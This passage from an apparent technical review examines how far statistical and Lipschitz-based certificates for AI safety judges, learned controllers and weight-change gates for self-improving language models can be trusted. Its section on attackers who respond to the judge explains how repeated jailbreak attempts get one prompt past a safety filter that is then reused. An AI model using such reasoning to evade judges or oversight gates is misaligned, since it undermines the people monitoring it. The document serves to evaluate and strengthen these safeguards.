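| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |

With enough data, the bounds are close to the measured error rates. The widely used LoRA add-ons take 0.8 to 28 million bits on BeaverTails, and even there their certified error rate is 100%. The small add-ons, however, have a test error on BeaverTails that is 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

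An ordinary test on held-out examples gave a tighter bound than the certificate once Lamb and colleagues held out around 10% of the data on the two smallest benchmarks. On Aegis, 1% was enough. The certificate is most useful when even that many examples can't be spared for testing.

The billions of frozen weights add nothing to the penalty, provided that nobody trained them on the certification examples. Lamb and colleagues know of no such overlap. Young's suspicion about Qwen3Guard concerns other datasets, but it is a reason to check this condition. If the original training did include the examples, the code in step 1 was not fixed independently of the data, and the bound no longer follows.

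Lamb and colleagues state that the certificate holds for only one combination of response generator, decoding settings, system prompt and prompt distribution, and that changing any of these requires a new calculation on labelled examples from the new distribution. Egida's responses come from ten different models, and Lamb and colleagues warn that the certificate for the mixture does not transfer to any single model. If each model supplied a tenth of the responses, the first transfer rule would apply with κ = 10 and turn a bound of 36% into 360%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

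### Policies that change their own inputs

A controller influences which states the system reaches, so updating it can invalidate the data used to test it. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) study a car that must avoid a pedestrian. Conformal prediction on recorded runs gives a radius around the pedestrian's predicted path. A smaller radius lets the car pass closer, but the pedestrian then reacts differently, so the recorded runs no longer match the new situation.

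They collect new runs after every update and enlarge the next radius:

next radius ≥ calibrated radius + S · (change in the car's controls).

S limits how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit change in the controls. In simulation, with this rule, the pedestrian stayed inside the radius at least 90% of the time, which met the target. When the planner recalibrated after each update but left out the second term, the pedestrian was almost never inside the radius in the early rounds.

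This remedy works where the two transfer rules do not. If an update moves every path by a centimetre, the old and new paths may not overlap at all, which makes τ equal to 1. Increasing the radius by one centimetre would still restore the guarantee.

One drawback is that the method is cautious, because it has to start from a radius already known to be safe and can shrink it only gradually. In a second test, with quadcopters, the first calibration gave a radius of about 1.31 metres, but the rule reduced the initial 8 metres only to 3.82.

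The other drawback is that S depends on Lipschitz constants for the car and the pedestrian, and includes a sum that grows with the number of steps. Over 50 steps, this sum is 50 if differences between two paths do not grow on their own, but about 1,164 if they can grow by 10% per step. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow users to replace S with an estimate from data, which makes the guarantee conditional again. Some safety proofs for learned controllers instead rely on keeping the system within a trusted region around the training data.

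Repeated updates also lower the overall confidence. Each round allows a 0.05 probability that its bound fails. Over twenty rounds these probabilities add up to 1, so there is no guarantee that all twenty bounds hold. Dividing 0.05 among the rounds fixes this and makes each bound only slightly more conservative. With 1,000 runs per round, the planner would use roughly the 95.5th percentile of the prediction errors instead of the 93.9th.

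### Attackers who respond to the judge

A judge, like a controller, can change its own inputs, because attackers learn what it blocks and change their prompts. Lamb and colleagues' certificates can include jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and Egida consists of such prompts. But the bound is an average over a population of prompts that the judge did not influence.

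Suppose a judge misses 5% of the jailbreak attempts in that population. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts from the same population has a 92% chance of getting at least one past the judge. The attacker can then keep submitting the successful prompt, and the judge's error rate on those inputs is 100%. The certificate remains true because it refers to the original population. If a certificate instead covers ordinary traffic in which only 1% of prompts are jailbreaks, the judge could miss all of them and still have an overall error rate of 1%.

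Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, try to include the response in the theory by giving each decision x its own distribution P_x. Their method samples from the current distribution, solves the scenario problem, deploys the solution and repeats. After each update, the scenario guarantee still refers to the previous decision's distribution. They assume that the probability of satisfying the constraint changes by at most a constant times the change in the decision. The violation level after an update is then at most ε plus that constant times the size of the update, by the reasoning behind the second transfer rule. They prove that the process converges if decisions affect the distribution weakly enough, but anyone applying the bound must also know the constant.

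In the example, a linear filter tries to block jailbreak prompts, and attackers rewrite their prompts in response. The filter and the prompts converge to a stable state. In the formulas as printed, however, the attackers' response increases the margin by which the filter classifies their prompts correctly. Attackers who followed these formulas would make their prompts easier to block, so the convergence is not evidence that a filter can keep up with real evasion.

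## How do safety proofs for learned controllers use estimated constants?

A controller chooses an action at every time step, and one bad choice can take the system into an unsafe state. A safety proof therefore has to cover every state the system might visit, including untested ones. Barrier certificates reduce the claim that the system stays safe for all future time to an inequality about a single step. Engineers often check the inequality at sampled states and rely on a Lipschitz constant to cover the states in between.

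### From a grid to every state

*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) explains how a barrier function can prove that a continuously moving system is safe. A barrier function B gives each state a number. The set where B is at most zero contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones. If B always decreases at the edge of this set, the system can never leave it.

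For a system that moves in steps, from x to f(x), a common condition is

q(x) = B(f(x)) − (1 − α) · B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the set,

where α is between 0 and 1. Since B(x) is at most zero inside the set, the condition makes B(f(x)) at most zero too, so the next state is also in the set.

Suppose q has Lipschitz constant L and every state in the set is within a distance h of some tested state. If q is at most −Lh at every tested state, it is at most zero throughout the set, because it can rise by at most Lh between a tested state and any state within h of it. This grid argument is the earlier correction for sampled margins, applied to q.

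The scenario-trained certificates of Kong and colleagues let the condition fail on a small fraction of states. The grid argument shows that the condition holds at every state, but it requires the Lipschitz constant L.

Suppose h is 0.01, L is estimated as 10, and the tested states just meet the required slack of 0.1. If L is really 12, q can rise by 0.12 between tested states and reach +0.02. The condition can then fail at any state more than 0.0083 from the nearest tested one. Such states make up a sixth of a line with tested points 0.02 apart, and two thirds of the volume of a six-dimensional ball of radius 0.01 around a tested state. If the condition fails at a state near the edge of the set, the system can step outside the set. It won't necessarily reach an unsafe state, but the proof no longer rules that out.

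Testing more densely or training a barrier function with more slack would fix this. Reducing the sample spacing h to 0.0083 takes about three times as many samples in six dimensions and six times as many in ten. But nobody would know that either fix was needed without knowing that L is 12.

### Planning with a learned model

In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) apply the same reasoning to a robot whose equations of motion f are unknown. They train a neural network g to predict the next state from the current state and control. The planner has only g, so it needs a bound on the prediction error f − g away from the training data.

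Let z be any pair of a state and a control, and let z̄ be the nearest pair in the training data. The error at z is at most the error at z̄ plus L · ‖z − z̄‖, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f − g. This constant can be much smaller than that of f if the network has captured most of the motion. Over a whole region, the error is at most

ε = L · b + e,

where b is the largest distance from any point of the region to the training data and e is the largest error on the training data. (Here ε is a distance, not a violation level.) In a one-dimensional illustration, L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e = 0.1161 give ε = 0.186.

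Their trusted domain is the union of balls of radius r around the training pairs, excluding pairs with unusually large errors. The robot can land up to ε away from the predicted state, so r must be larger than ε to leave it room inside the domain. Because b is at most r, r exceeds ε if L is below 1 and r is above e / (1 − L). With e = 0.1, r must exceed 0.125 if L is 0.2, and 1 if L is 0.9.

A larger domain may include steeper parts of the error, so the algorithm estimates L again each time it increases r. It stops when r exceeds ε and fails if L reaches 1. This rule makes the algorithm slightly more likely to stop on an underestimate of L, because a low estimate makes ε smaller and r exceeds it sooner.

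The robot then moves as follows:

1. The planner uses g to find a path to the goal that stays at least ε inside the trusted domain and at least ε away from obstacles.
2. After the first move, the robot is within ε of the planned state.
3. From its actual position, the controller computes the control that would take it exactly to the next planned state if g were correct.
4. The real move misses that state by at most ε, and the process repeats.

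Errors therefore do not build up, and the guarantee covers a path of any length. Step 3 requires at least as many controls as state variables, and a suitable control must exist wherever the robot might be within ε of the plan. To check that such a control exists, Knuth and colleagues give the network the form g(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)u and use the Lipschitz constants of g₀ and g₁, which brings the number of constants the proof needs to three.

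### An upper confidence limit for each constant

These proofs use constants estimated with the extreme value method, which fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest slopes between sampled pairs of points. If the fit passes a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the estimate is the fitted endpoint plus 1.96 standard errors, which is meant to exceed the true constant with probability 0.975. For three constants, the joint probability is 0.975³, or 0.927, if the estimates are independent. Without that assumption, it is still at least 0.925, because the chance of any error is at most the sum of the three individual chances, 0.075.

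Knuth and colleagues state that the 0.975 probability is valid only as the number of slopes in each batch goes to infinity. For the finite batches they used, nothing bounds the difference between 0.975 and the true probability.

The added margins are also small, at 0.6% of the fitted endpoint in the first test, 5.4% for a quadrotor, and 1.1% and 6.4% in two tests with a robot arm. They cover the uncertainty in fitting the curve, but not the errors from choosing the wrong shape for the curve or missing a steep region, which can be much larger.

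The first arm test shows that an application can be far from the limit. Its estimate for f − g used 275 points, which form only 137 separate pairs, so the batches must have been few or small unless they shared points. The data also came from expert trajectories and random variations around them, although the method requires independent, uniform samples from the domain.

A proof is at least possible for g₀ and g₁, because their weights are known. Knuth and colleagues considered one method that gives tight upper bounds, but it could not handle networks of the size they used. In the quadrotor and arm tests, g₀(x) = x, so its constant is exactly 1. f − g has no weights to inspect, because f is the unknown system.

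### What the robot trials tested

Knuth and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation. The baseline was a planner that used a learned model but ignored the trusted domain and did not check that step 3 was possible. Errors are distances between the planned and actual states, measured while the controller corrects the robot's course at every step.

| Test | Bound ε | Worst error, their planner | Worst error, baseline | Runs |
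|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D system | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 | 70 |
| Quadrotor | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153.26 | 100 |
| Robot arm | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.265 | 25 |

Knuth and colleagues also planned paths around obstacles. The quadrotor completed 500 runs without a collision, and the arm completed 20. In the arm's obstacle runs, the worst error was 0.107, just under the bound of 0.111. The planner checked for collisions by drawing random arm positions within ε of the path, and they acknowledge that this check can miss a collision. The arm's safety therefore depends on this sampling as well as the sampling used to estimate the constants.

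Each tracking error in these runs equals the network's prediction error at the state and control the robot had just used. An error above ε would have disproved the bound. Errors below ε are expected if the constant is correct, but also if it is too small because of a steep region away from the robot's path. The quadrotor's observed errors were less than a tenth of the bound, so these runs could hardly have revealed an underestimate.

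The collision counts bound the collision rate even if all three constants are wrong. By the zero-failure formula, 500 collision-free runs put the rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence, for plans generated in the same way on the same course. Twenty collision-free runs put it below 14%. The comparison with the baseline is also good evidence that a robot should stay close to its training data, whatever the exact value of L.

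### A certified barrier with a sampled constant

More recent work still uses sampled constants. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) reduces the number of samples the grid argument needs. Deep inside the safe set, B is far below zero, so it can rise considerably in one step without the system leaving the set. Samples can be further apart there than near the edge.

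They divide the set into layers according to the value of B. In a layer where B is at most −γ, the gap between samples may be as large as

(δ + (ᾱ − α) · γ) / (L_B · (L_f + 1 − ᾱ)).

Here δ is the slack at the tested states, α is the decay rate used in the test, and ᾱ is the less demanding rate that the proof establishes. L_B and L_f are upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the barrier function and of the system under its controller.

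The example has two state variables, with L_B = 1.6854 and L_f = 1.4325. For ᾱ = 0.4, the formula allows a gap of about 0.042 in the innermost layer but only 0.0034 at the edge. Using 32 layers reduced the number of samples from 2,788,210 to 273,676.

Because the samples are random, the result has a confidence level. If each layer has confidence 1 − θ, all q layers together have confidence (1 − θ)^q. With 32 layers and θ = 0.01, that is 72%. Raising it to 95% requires lowering θ to about 0.0016, which takes about a third more samples. The proof removes the violation level using an argument from Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, who turned a scenario guarantee into one that holds for every point.

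That step is flawed when the layers are thin. The proof measures a failing region by the largest ball that fits inside it and concludes that every failing state is about that close to a good one. But in a layer 0.001 thick, a failing strip 0.2 long fits only a ball of radius 0.0005, although its midpoint is 0.1 from the nearest good state in the layer. A regular grid with no gap wider than the formula allows would avoid the problem.

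Even without this flaw, the confidence level would not account for an error in L_f. The theorem requires an upper bound, but the algorithm's simplest option is the largest slope among sampled pairs of states, which Mulagaleti and Del Prete describe as a lower bound. They consider the choice of estimation method outside the scope of their paper.

In this example, the error would be easy to guard against. If L_f were 20% higher, the allowed gap would shrink by about 12% and the number of samples would rise by about 30%. Doubling L_f as a precaution would roughly triple the number of samples. Proving a bound on L_f also looks feasible, because the equations of motion are known and the controller is a small network whose output is clipped to a fixed range. Mulagaleti and Del Prete mention the alternative of computing the controller's constant and combining it with the equations. This isn't possible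 for a system whose equations are unknown.

### What "deterministic" takes for granted

Samari and colleagues survey methods for such systems. They describe the guarantee from a grid and a Lipschitz constant as deterministic if the system itself has no randomness, because it involves neither a violation level nor a confidence level. If random samples replace the grid, the guarantee has a confidence level but still no violation level. Their theorem for the grid is the argument given above.

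The theorem is correct, but it takes L as given. L depends on the unknown equations of motion because the condition contains them. Samari and colleagues note that a finite L exists if the condition is locally Lipschitz and the set of states is closed and bounded, but this does not give its value. The value must come from physical knowledge or be estimated from data, and if it is estimated, the guarantee is conditional on the estimate.

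A deterministic guarantee can be less trustworthy than a probabilistic one. A grid guarantee permits no violations, but if its Lipschitz constant is estimated from sampled slopes, nobody knows how likely the guarantee is to be false. A scenario guarantee needs no Lipschitz constant, so although it permits some violations, its chance of being false can be bounded at, for example, 10⁻⁹.

Samari and colleagues also note that both approaches mainly suit simulators, because they require starting the system from many chosen states. The result then applies to the simulator, and extending it to the real machine requires a bound on how much the two differ.

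### How many samples a reachable set needs

In the grid argument, L determines how densely we must sample. The required density depends much more strongly on L over longer periods. Suppose we want to find all the states a system can be in at time T, starting from any state in a given set. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the system's equations of motion, two trajectories that start close together can be e^(LT) times as far apart at time T, so the gaps between samples can grow by the same factor.

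*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* proves that the number of samples needed to recover the reachable set to within a distance r grows in the worst case as (e^(LT) · R / r)ⁿ, apart from factors that matter less. Here n is the dimension and R is the size of the starting set. The upper bound shows that about this many samples are enough to leave no part of the set more than r from a sample. It assumes that the starting set has no thin spikes and that every part of it has a reasonable chance of being sampled. The lower bound applies to every method that uses independent samples. With fewer samples than

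e^(nLT) · (R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/2δ) / 2ⁿ⁺¹,

any such method has an error above r with probability greater than δ on at least one system in the class.

For n = 6, L = 1, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 7.3 million samples at T = 1 and 2.9 billion at T = 2. If L is 1.2, the bound at T = 2 rises to 32 billion. Underestimating L by 17% therefore makes the sample size at T = 2 11 times too small, compared with three times for the same error in the earlier six-dimensional grid.

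These are worst-case results, and the lower bound does not cover methods that choose each new sample based on earlier ones. The paper tested one such method on simulated robot arms. With four state variables, halving the error took about 12 times as many uniform samples or 7 times as many targeted ones. With eight, the factors were about 65 and 23. Targeted sampling lowered the factors considerably, but they still rose steeply with the number of state variables.

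Some methods avoid dense sampling by surrounding each simulated trajectory with a tube wide enough to contain nearby trajectories. The tube's width depends on a Lipschitz constant or a similar growth rate. According to the paper, tight constants are rarely available for learned systems.

### Guessed norms in safe Bayesian optimisation

Engineers who tune a controller on a real machine face a related problem with a different constant. Each setting they try must be safe, for example by keeping a performance score above a threshold. SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for this task, starts from settings known to be safe and gradually tries settings farther away. It uses the scores measured so far to predict the score μ(x) at each untried setting, with an uncertainty σ(x). It assumes the true score lies between μ(x) − βσ(x) and μ(x) + βσ(x).

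A theorem requires β to be at least the sum of a term for measurement noise and the norm of the unknown function, which measures how large and how rough the function is. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that this norm is very hard to derive from ordinary engineering knowledge. To their knowledge, every implementation had instead set β by a rule of thumb, such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the safety guarantee.

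They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with norm 10, for which the theorem requires β to be at least 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 sets of noisy measurements. The function left the predicted band somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, though this number varied widely between functions. The test was demanding because the measurements came from only a quarter of the interval on which they checked the band. They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant, but they had set it 10% above the steepest slope found on a fine grid, so the guessed β probably caused the unsafe choices.

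Measurements alone cannot give an upper bound on the norm. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain that the smallest-norm function passing through all the data can be computed, but its norm is only a lower bound on the true function's norm. They therefore compute this lower bound for increasingly dense sets of points and extrapolate to zero spacing between points. Unlike the extreme value fit, the extrapolation uses a convergence rate that they prove for a broad class of sufficiently smooth functions.

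The two algorithms from Wenzel and colleagues give accurate estimates. For one sine function with a norm of 64.69, they returned 64.73 and 65.03. The second is meant to give an upper bound, and the paper reports that it always did where the true norm was known. The paper's own table has one tiny exception, an estimate of 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880. Wenzel and colleagues call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" because the theorem describes a limit and the data are finite. The algorithms also need noise-free measurements on a dense grid, and every grid point has to be safe to try, so they suit a controller that one can evaluate offline but not a machine that might break.

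*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) generates random functions and uses the scenario approach to find an upper bound on the true function's norm that holds with a stated probability and confidence. The proof assumes that the true function's norm is an independent draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. This assumption is hard to test because there is only one true function.

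Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, an algorithm that decides what is safe without using the norm. It needs only a Lipschitz constant L and a bound on the measurement noise. Suppose the safety threshold is 0, a setting has a measured score of 1, the noise is at most 0.1 and L is 3. The true score is then at least 0.9, so every setting within 0.3 of that one is safe. The factor β still influences which safe setting the algorithm tries next, but a poor choice of β can only slow the search.

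A Lipschitz constant is easier to judge than a norm because it has a direct physical meaning, which is how fast the score can change with the setting. But its value has to be right. If L is really 4.5 in the example, only settings within 0.2 are certain to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues add that engineers cannot estimate L by experimenting on the machine, because each experiment would already have to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests taking L from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations. A constant estimated from simulation runs is again a sampled slope, and it describes the simulator rather than the machine.

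## Do estimated constants support safety claims about language models?

Engineers can sometimes derive a controller's constant from physics, or at least use physics to show that an estimate is implausible. They cannot do this for language models, which also have far more parameters. A Lipschitz constant applies more naturally to a language model's weights and internal activations, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts, than to its prompts, which are discrete.

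### A gate for changes to the weights

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (its GPT-2 test was the first example of a conditional guarantee above) considers an AI system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters. A gate has to accept or reject each proposal. Suppose the current parameters θ₀ are known to be safe with margin m, and the quantity that defines safety changes by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space. The gate then accepts new parameters θ only if

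‖θ − θ₀‖ < r = m / L.

This is the margin-over-Lipschitz certificate applied to weights instead of pixels, and the proof is the same. The gate also needs very little compute, because it only calculates one distance.

The paper's case for this gate depends on a theorem about classifiers meant to separate safe changes from unsafe ones. If the two kinds overlap in the features a classifier uses, the classifier can reduce its false acceptances to zero only by rejecting practically all safe changes. In one worked example, a system proposes a million changes and is allowed one expected false acceptance in total. A classifier could accept about 87 safe changes under that limit, while the ball gate could accept about 500,000.

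The second figure assumes that the ball contains no unsafe changes. If L is an underestimate, the gate can accept unsafe changes, as a classifier can. Nobody would know how often, because the gate's false acceptance rate of zero was derived from the theorem, not measured.

Even with a correct L, the guarantee covers only the scenarios or texts used to define the margin. The gate also accepts only versions within r of θ₀, so moving further requires a new ball around an accepted version, with a new margin and a new constant.

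According to the abstract, the absence of false acceptances for GPT-2, with 147,456 adapted parameters, is "conditional" on the estimated constant L. For systems with up to 17,408 parameters, it is unconditional because the paper uses analytical bounds there. Both results rest on the same theorem and differ only in the source of L.

The paper also gives a formula for L in transformers, the networks behind GPT-2 and other language models. For GPT-2 it yields a radius of 0.00018 per layer, enough for about 3.5 fine-tuning steps. The tabulated figures imply that the network's output is allowed to change by 0.3, shared equally among the layers, so this radius is not directly comparable with one based on perplexity. As printed, the formula is not an established upper bound, because it omits factors that appear in its own derivation, including the squared length of the layer's normalised input.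 The layer-by-layer check stated with it also omits the amplification by later layers.

### What random directions reveal about GPT-2

The GPT-2 test used LoRA, which freezes a model and trains small matrices added to it. After 30 training steps, perplexity on held-out text was 16.3. The paper defined a model as safe if its perplexity was below twice that value, which gives the margin of 16.31.

The test estimated L by shifting the LoRA parameters along 100 random directions, at seven distances between 0.1% and 50% of the parameters' norm, and measuring the change in perplexity. The resulting constant of 0.168 includes a safety factor of five, so the measured slope was about 0.034.

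Sampling random directions is a poor way to find the steepest slope, as the pairwise slopes for images showed. For a nearly linear function of 147,456 parameters, the slope along a random direction is typically only 1/√147,456, or 1/384, of the steepest. The largest slope among 100 random directions is typically about 2.7 times that, or 1/140 of the steepest. If the largest slope observed was 0.034, the steepest could easily be about 4.7. The constant used in the certificate is only five times the largest observed slope, so the steepest slope could easily be about 28 times that constant.

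The certified radius might still be valid despite the error, because the paper caps it at 2.53, half the norm of the LoRA parameters. That radius is valid as long as L is at most 16.31 / 2.53 = 6.4 inside the ball, and 4.7 meets that condition. But if 0.034 was instead a typical slope among the 100, the steepest would be about 13 and the valid radius about 1.3. So the cap provides much more protection than the factor of five, but whether it is enough depends on how the slopes were distributed.

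Both calculations assume that perplexity is nearly linear across the ball. Random probes miss curvature much more easily. Suppose perplexity rises with the square of the distance moved along one direction, does not change along any other, and reaches the safety limit at a distance of 2. A random change of length 2.53 moves only about 2.53 / 384 = 0.0066 along the dangerous direction, which raises perplexity by about 0.0002. Every random probe would look harmless, although the ball contains a change that exceeds the limit.

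Perplexity also tends to rise faster as it gets higher, because it is the exponential of the average prediction loss. If the loss increases at a constant rate, perplexity rises twice as fast at the limit as at the starting point, which alone can use up a safety factor of two.

Anyone with the weights can run a better test by computing the gradient of perplexity at θ₀ and then using gradient ascent to look for steeper places and unsafe changes elsewhere in the ball. The search would not prove a value for L, but it would expose the kind of error just described. It would also be closer to the intended use, because a system that improves itself by training chooses its changes with gradients and can therefore move in directions that random probes almost never take.

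### What the trial changes show

All 50 trial changes inside the ball were safe, so the zero-failure formula puts the failure rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to random changes drawn in the same way, not to changes chosen by training or by an attacker.

The lowest margin among the 50 was 16.26, only 0.3% below the full margin of 16.31. This suggests that the Lipschitz bound is loose inside the ball, although *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* takes it as confirmation that the bound is tight. A bound is tight if the quantity can change nearly as much as the bound allows. With L = 0.168, the margin may fall by 0.168 × 2.53 = 0.43 at the edge of the ball, but the largest observed fall was 0.05, about an eighth of that. Either L is larger than necessary or the trials missed the directions in which the margin falls fastest,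 and the margin would barely move in either case.

The 100 trial changes outside the ball are more informative. Eight were unsafe, all longer than 1.5 times the radius, or about 3.8. If 0.168 were a valid constant at all distances, no change shorter than m / L, or 97, could be unsafe. An unsafe change of length 5, for example, would require a slope of at least 3.3 somewhere along its path, about 19 times the estimate. The steep part could lie outside the ball, so this would not disprove the certificate at 2.53, but it would show that perplexity can rise far faster than the rate estimated from the probes.

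The paper also presents the eight failures as evidence that the ball's boundary is meaningful. But the boundary comes from the cap at half the parameter norm, and no trial change failed between the boundary and 1.5 times the radius.

The gate's reported acceptance rate for safe changes, 0.352, also needs care because it depends on how many trial changes were inside the ball and how many were outside. The rate matches 50 / 142, the number of safe trial changes inside the ball divided by the total number of safe trial changes. Testing 100 changes inside and 50 outside would have given a much higher rate with the same gate and model.

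The paper argues in its discussion that the conditional claim is still better than a classifier's error rate, because the constant's estimated value is a falsifiable engineering claim that gets stronger with better estimation. The value is falsifiable, since a single slope steeper than the estimate would refute it, but more sampling can never prove that the estimate is an upper bound.

### Errors that pass through many blocks

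A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which modifies the previous block's output. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) replaces these blocks with explicit copies that people can inspect or edit, and bounds how much the rebuilt model's output can differ from the original's.

Suppose the copy of block i differs from the original by at most εᵢ on every input, and each block has Lipschitz constant Lᵢ. An error that enters a block leaves it at most Lᵢ times as large, and the block's own copying error comes on top. Following the errors through the stack gives

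total error ≤ Σ εᵢ × (product of the constants of all later blocks).

Andric proved this in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof shows that the bound follows from the constants, but not that the constants are correct. Andric describes the Lipschitz property of real transformer blocks as a modelling assumption.

Small mistakes in these constants multiply from block to block. TinyLlama, one of the three models in the experiments, has 22 blocks, so an error in the first block passes through 21 others. If each true constant is 10% larger than assumed, the bound understates the first block's contribution by a factor of 1.1²¹, or about 7.4. If each is 50% larger, the factor is about 5,000.

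Andric's measurements suggest that some of TinyLlama's blocks amplify errors, contrary to the simplest assumption, that Lᵢ ≤ 1 for every block. Under that assumption, the copying errors would merely add up. The five copying errors in the paper's summary table range from 0.002 to 0.041. If no other block had a larger error, the sum for all 22 would be at most 0.9, but the rebuilt model's internal activations differed from the original's by up to 2.13. In another test, Andric weakened part of block 15, which changed that block's output by about 4.3 and the final activations by up to 42. That is a tenfold increase over six blocks, or nearly 50% per block.

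Bounds computed from the weights, by contrast, overestimate the constants. For the same five blocks, Andric combined analytical bounds for attention with locally certified bounds for the rest of the block, and got constants between 160,000 and 600,000. Multiplying 21 constants of that size gives a number with more than a hundred digits. The locally certified bounds also hold only within a ball of radius 1, and the accumulated error of 2.13 may fall outside it.

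The copying errors are also estimates. The theorem requires a bound for every possible input, but Andric measured the errors on only ten prompts, with a total of 251 tokens (words or pieces of words). The test was also easy, because the copies use the original weights and differ only through numerical details. The rebuilt TinyLlama's perplexity was within 0.00006 of the original's, which is good evidence that the copying worked on these prompts. Andric states that the global bound is conditional and gives no formal guarantee for all inputs of a real language model.

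### Random changes to a prompt

Lipschitz constants also appear in guarantees about prompts. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, study harmless variations such as typing errors and changes of format. They model a variation as a random change of at most c in each of n numbers that represent the prompt. For N prompts, with probability at least 1 − φ, an output with Lipschitz constant γ then changes by less than

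C + c · γ · √(2n · ln(2N/φ)).

C is the largest average shift that the random changes cause for any of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues show that this shift can be substantial in language models and that subtracting a correction from the output can reduce it.

The formula does not make good use of γ. If distance is Euclidean, a change within these limits has length at most c√n, so the ordinary worst-case bound is cγ√n, which is always smaller than the second term alone. For 100 prompts and φ = 0.05, it is about a quarter the size of that term, and it also covers adversarial changes. Both bounds fail if γ is an underestimate.

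Zhou and colleagues also point out that some parts of a language model may have no finite Lipschitz constant, and they give a second formula that uses the variance of the output instead. Because variance is an average, sampling can bound it with a stated confidence when the outputs have a known range, which is impossible for γ. However, the guarantee applies only to random variations like those modeled, not to a prompt that someone wrote to cause trouble.

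### Estimates behind a checker

An estimated constant does less harm if a later step can catch its errors. In *Reference-Tail Trust*, Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026) built a system with such a step for graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as papers that cite one another. They did not test it on language models, but like the ball gate, it addresses the problem of how to let a trained network change without losing what already works.

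The system keeps the old network's weights fixed and lets a learned update modify its internal activations:

1. While the network runs, a provisional estimate of how strongly the later layers amplify changes limits the size of each modification.
2. Once the run is complete, a separate checker recomputes the amplification from the weights and the activations that actually occurred. Its bounds cover a surrounding region, not just the sampled points, and it rounds all numbers in the safe direction.
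3. If the total stays within a fixed budget, the system returns the new prediction. If not, it tries tighter bounds, and if those also fail, it returns the old network's prediction.

With a budget of H for one prediction, each class keeps at least e^(−H) times the probability that the old network gave it, which is about 37% of that probability when H = 1. A second budget limits the average damage across a batch of predictions to 0.05 nats (units of prediction loss based on natural logarithms).

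Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez tested the effect of wrong estimates by setting the provisional amplification factors 30% too low. This produced 214 batches that violated the limits, and the checker caught all of them. The system returned the old predictions for those batches, so the underestimates made the update less useful but not less safe. The GPT-2 gate has no such second step, so an underestimate there affects the radius without being corrected.

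The checker's bounds were also tight enough to be useful. The certified damage was typically 1.6 times the exact damage, compared with the astronomical overestimate for TinyLlama. The bounds were tighter partly because they only have to hold near one run, and because the update acts only on the second half of the network's 32 layers. The checker also rejected all 10,000 planted violations. With the safe rounding switched off, 3 of 2,048 certificates fell below the true damage, by at most a millionth of a nat.

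A separate audit counted how often the update made results noticeably worse, defined as raising a batch's loss by more than 0.002 nats. This happened in 12 of 2,048 batches, so the rate is below 0.95% with 95% confidence. The system fell back on the old network in only seven batches.

When the researchers replaced the learned update with changes designed to do harm, the proved bound held but the audited failure rate did not. The checker released 41% of these batches. The worst of them raised the loss by 0.049 nats, just inside the guaranteed limit of 0.05, and the average rise was 0.029, more than ten times the audit's threshold. The audited rate did not hold because it applies only to updates and inputs like those the audit sampled. Reducing the budget to 0.002 nats makes a rise above the threshold impossible, but it also cuts the average benefit of the update by about two thirds.

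For a language model, a floor of this kind would keep likely outputs from becoming very unlikely, but it would only weakly limit how likely an unlikely output could become. By the formula in the paper, an output with a probability of 0.1% under the old network could rise to 63% with H = 1, and to 5% with H = 0.05. That is little protection if the output is dangerous. The drop that the floor allows also compounds over a text. With H = 0.05 for every token, a refusal of 100 tokens could become e⁵, or about 150, times less likely.

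### From a bounded change to safe behaviour

Even a correct constant supports a guarantee only about the quantity it describes. The GPT-2 gate limits perplexity on ordinary text, but a model can predict such text well and still help with harmful requests. A more relevant quantity is the unsafe rate, the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge labels unsafe.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, derive a bound on how much a model's unsafe rate can change during safety fine-tuning. They fine-tune a small reasoning model with a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. If the unsafe rate has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the weights, it can change by at most L times the distance the weights move. If each update direction has a norm of at most Γ, that distance is at most 0.053Γ after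 their 150 updates, compared with a bound of 0.075Γ without the penalty.

The paper estimates neither L nor Γ, and states that the result is "not a safety certificate". One reason is that the bound limits improvement as much as deterioration. It only keeps the model close to where it started, and the starting model was the one the method was meant to make safer.

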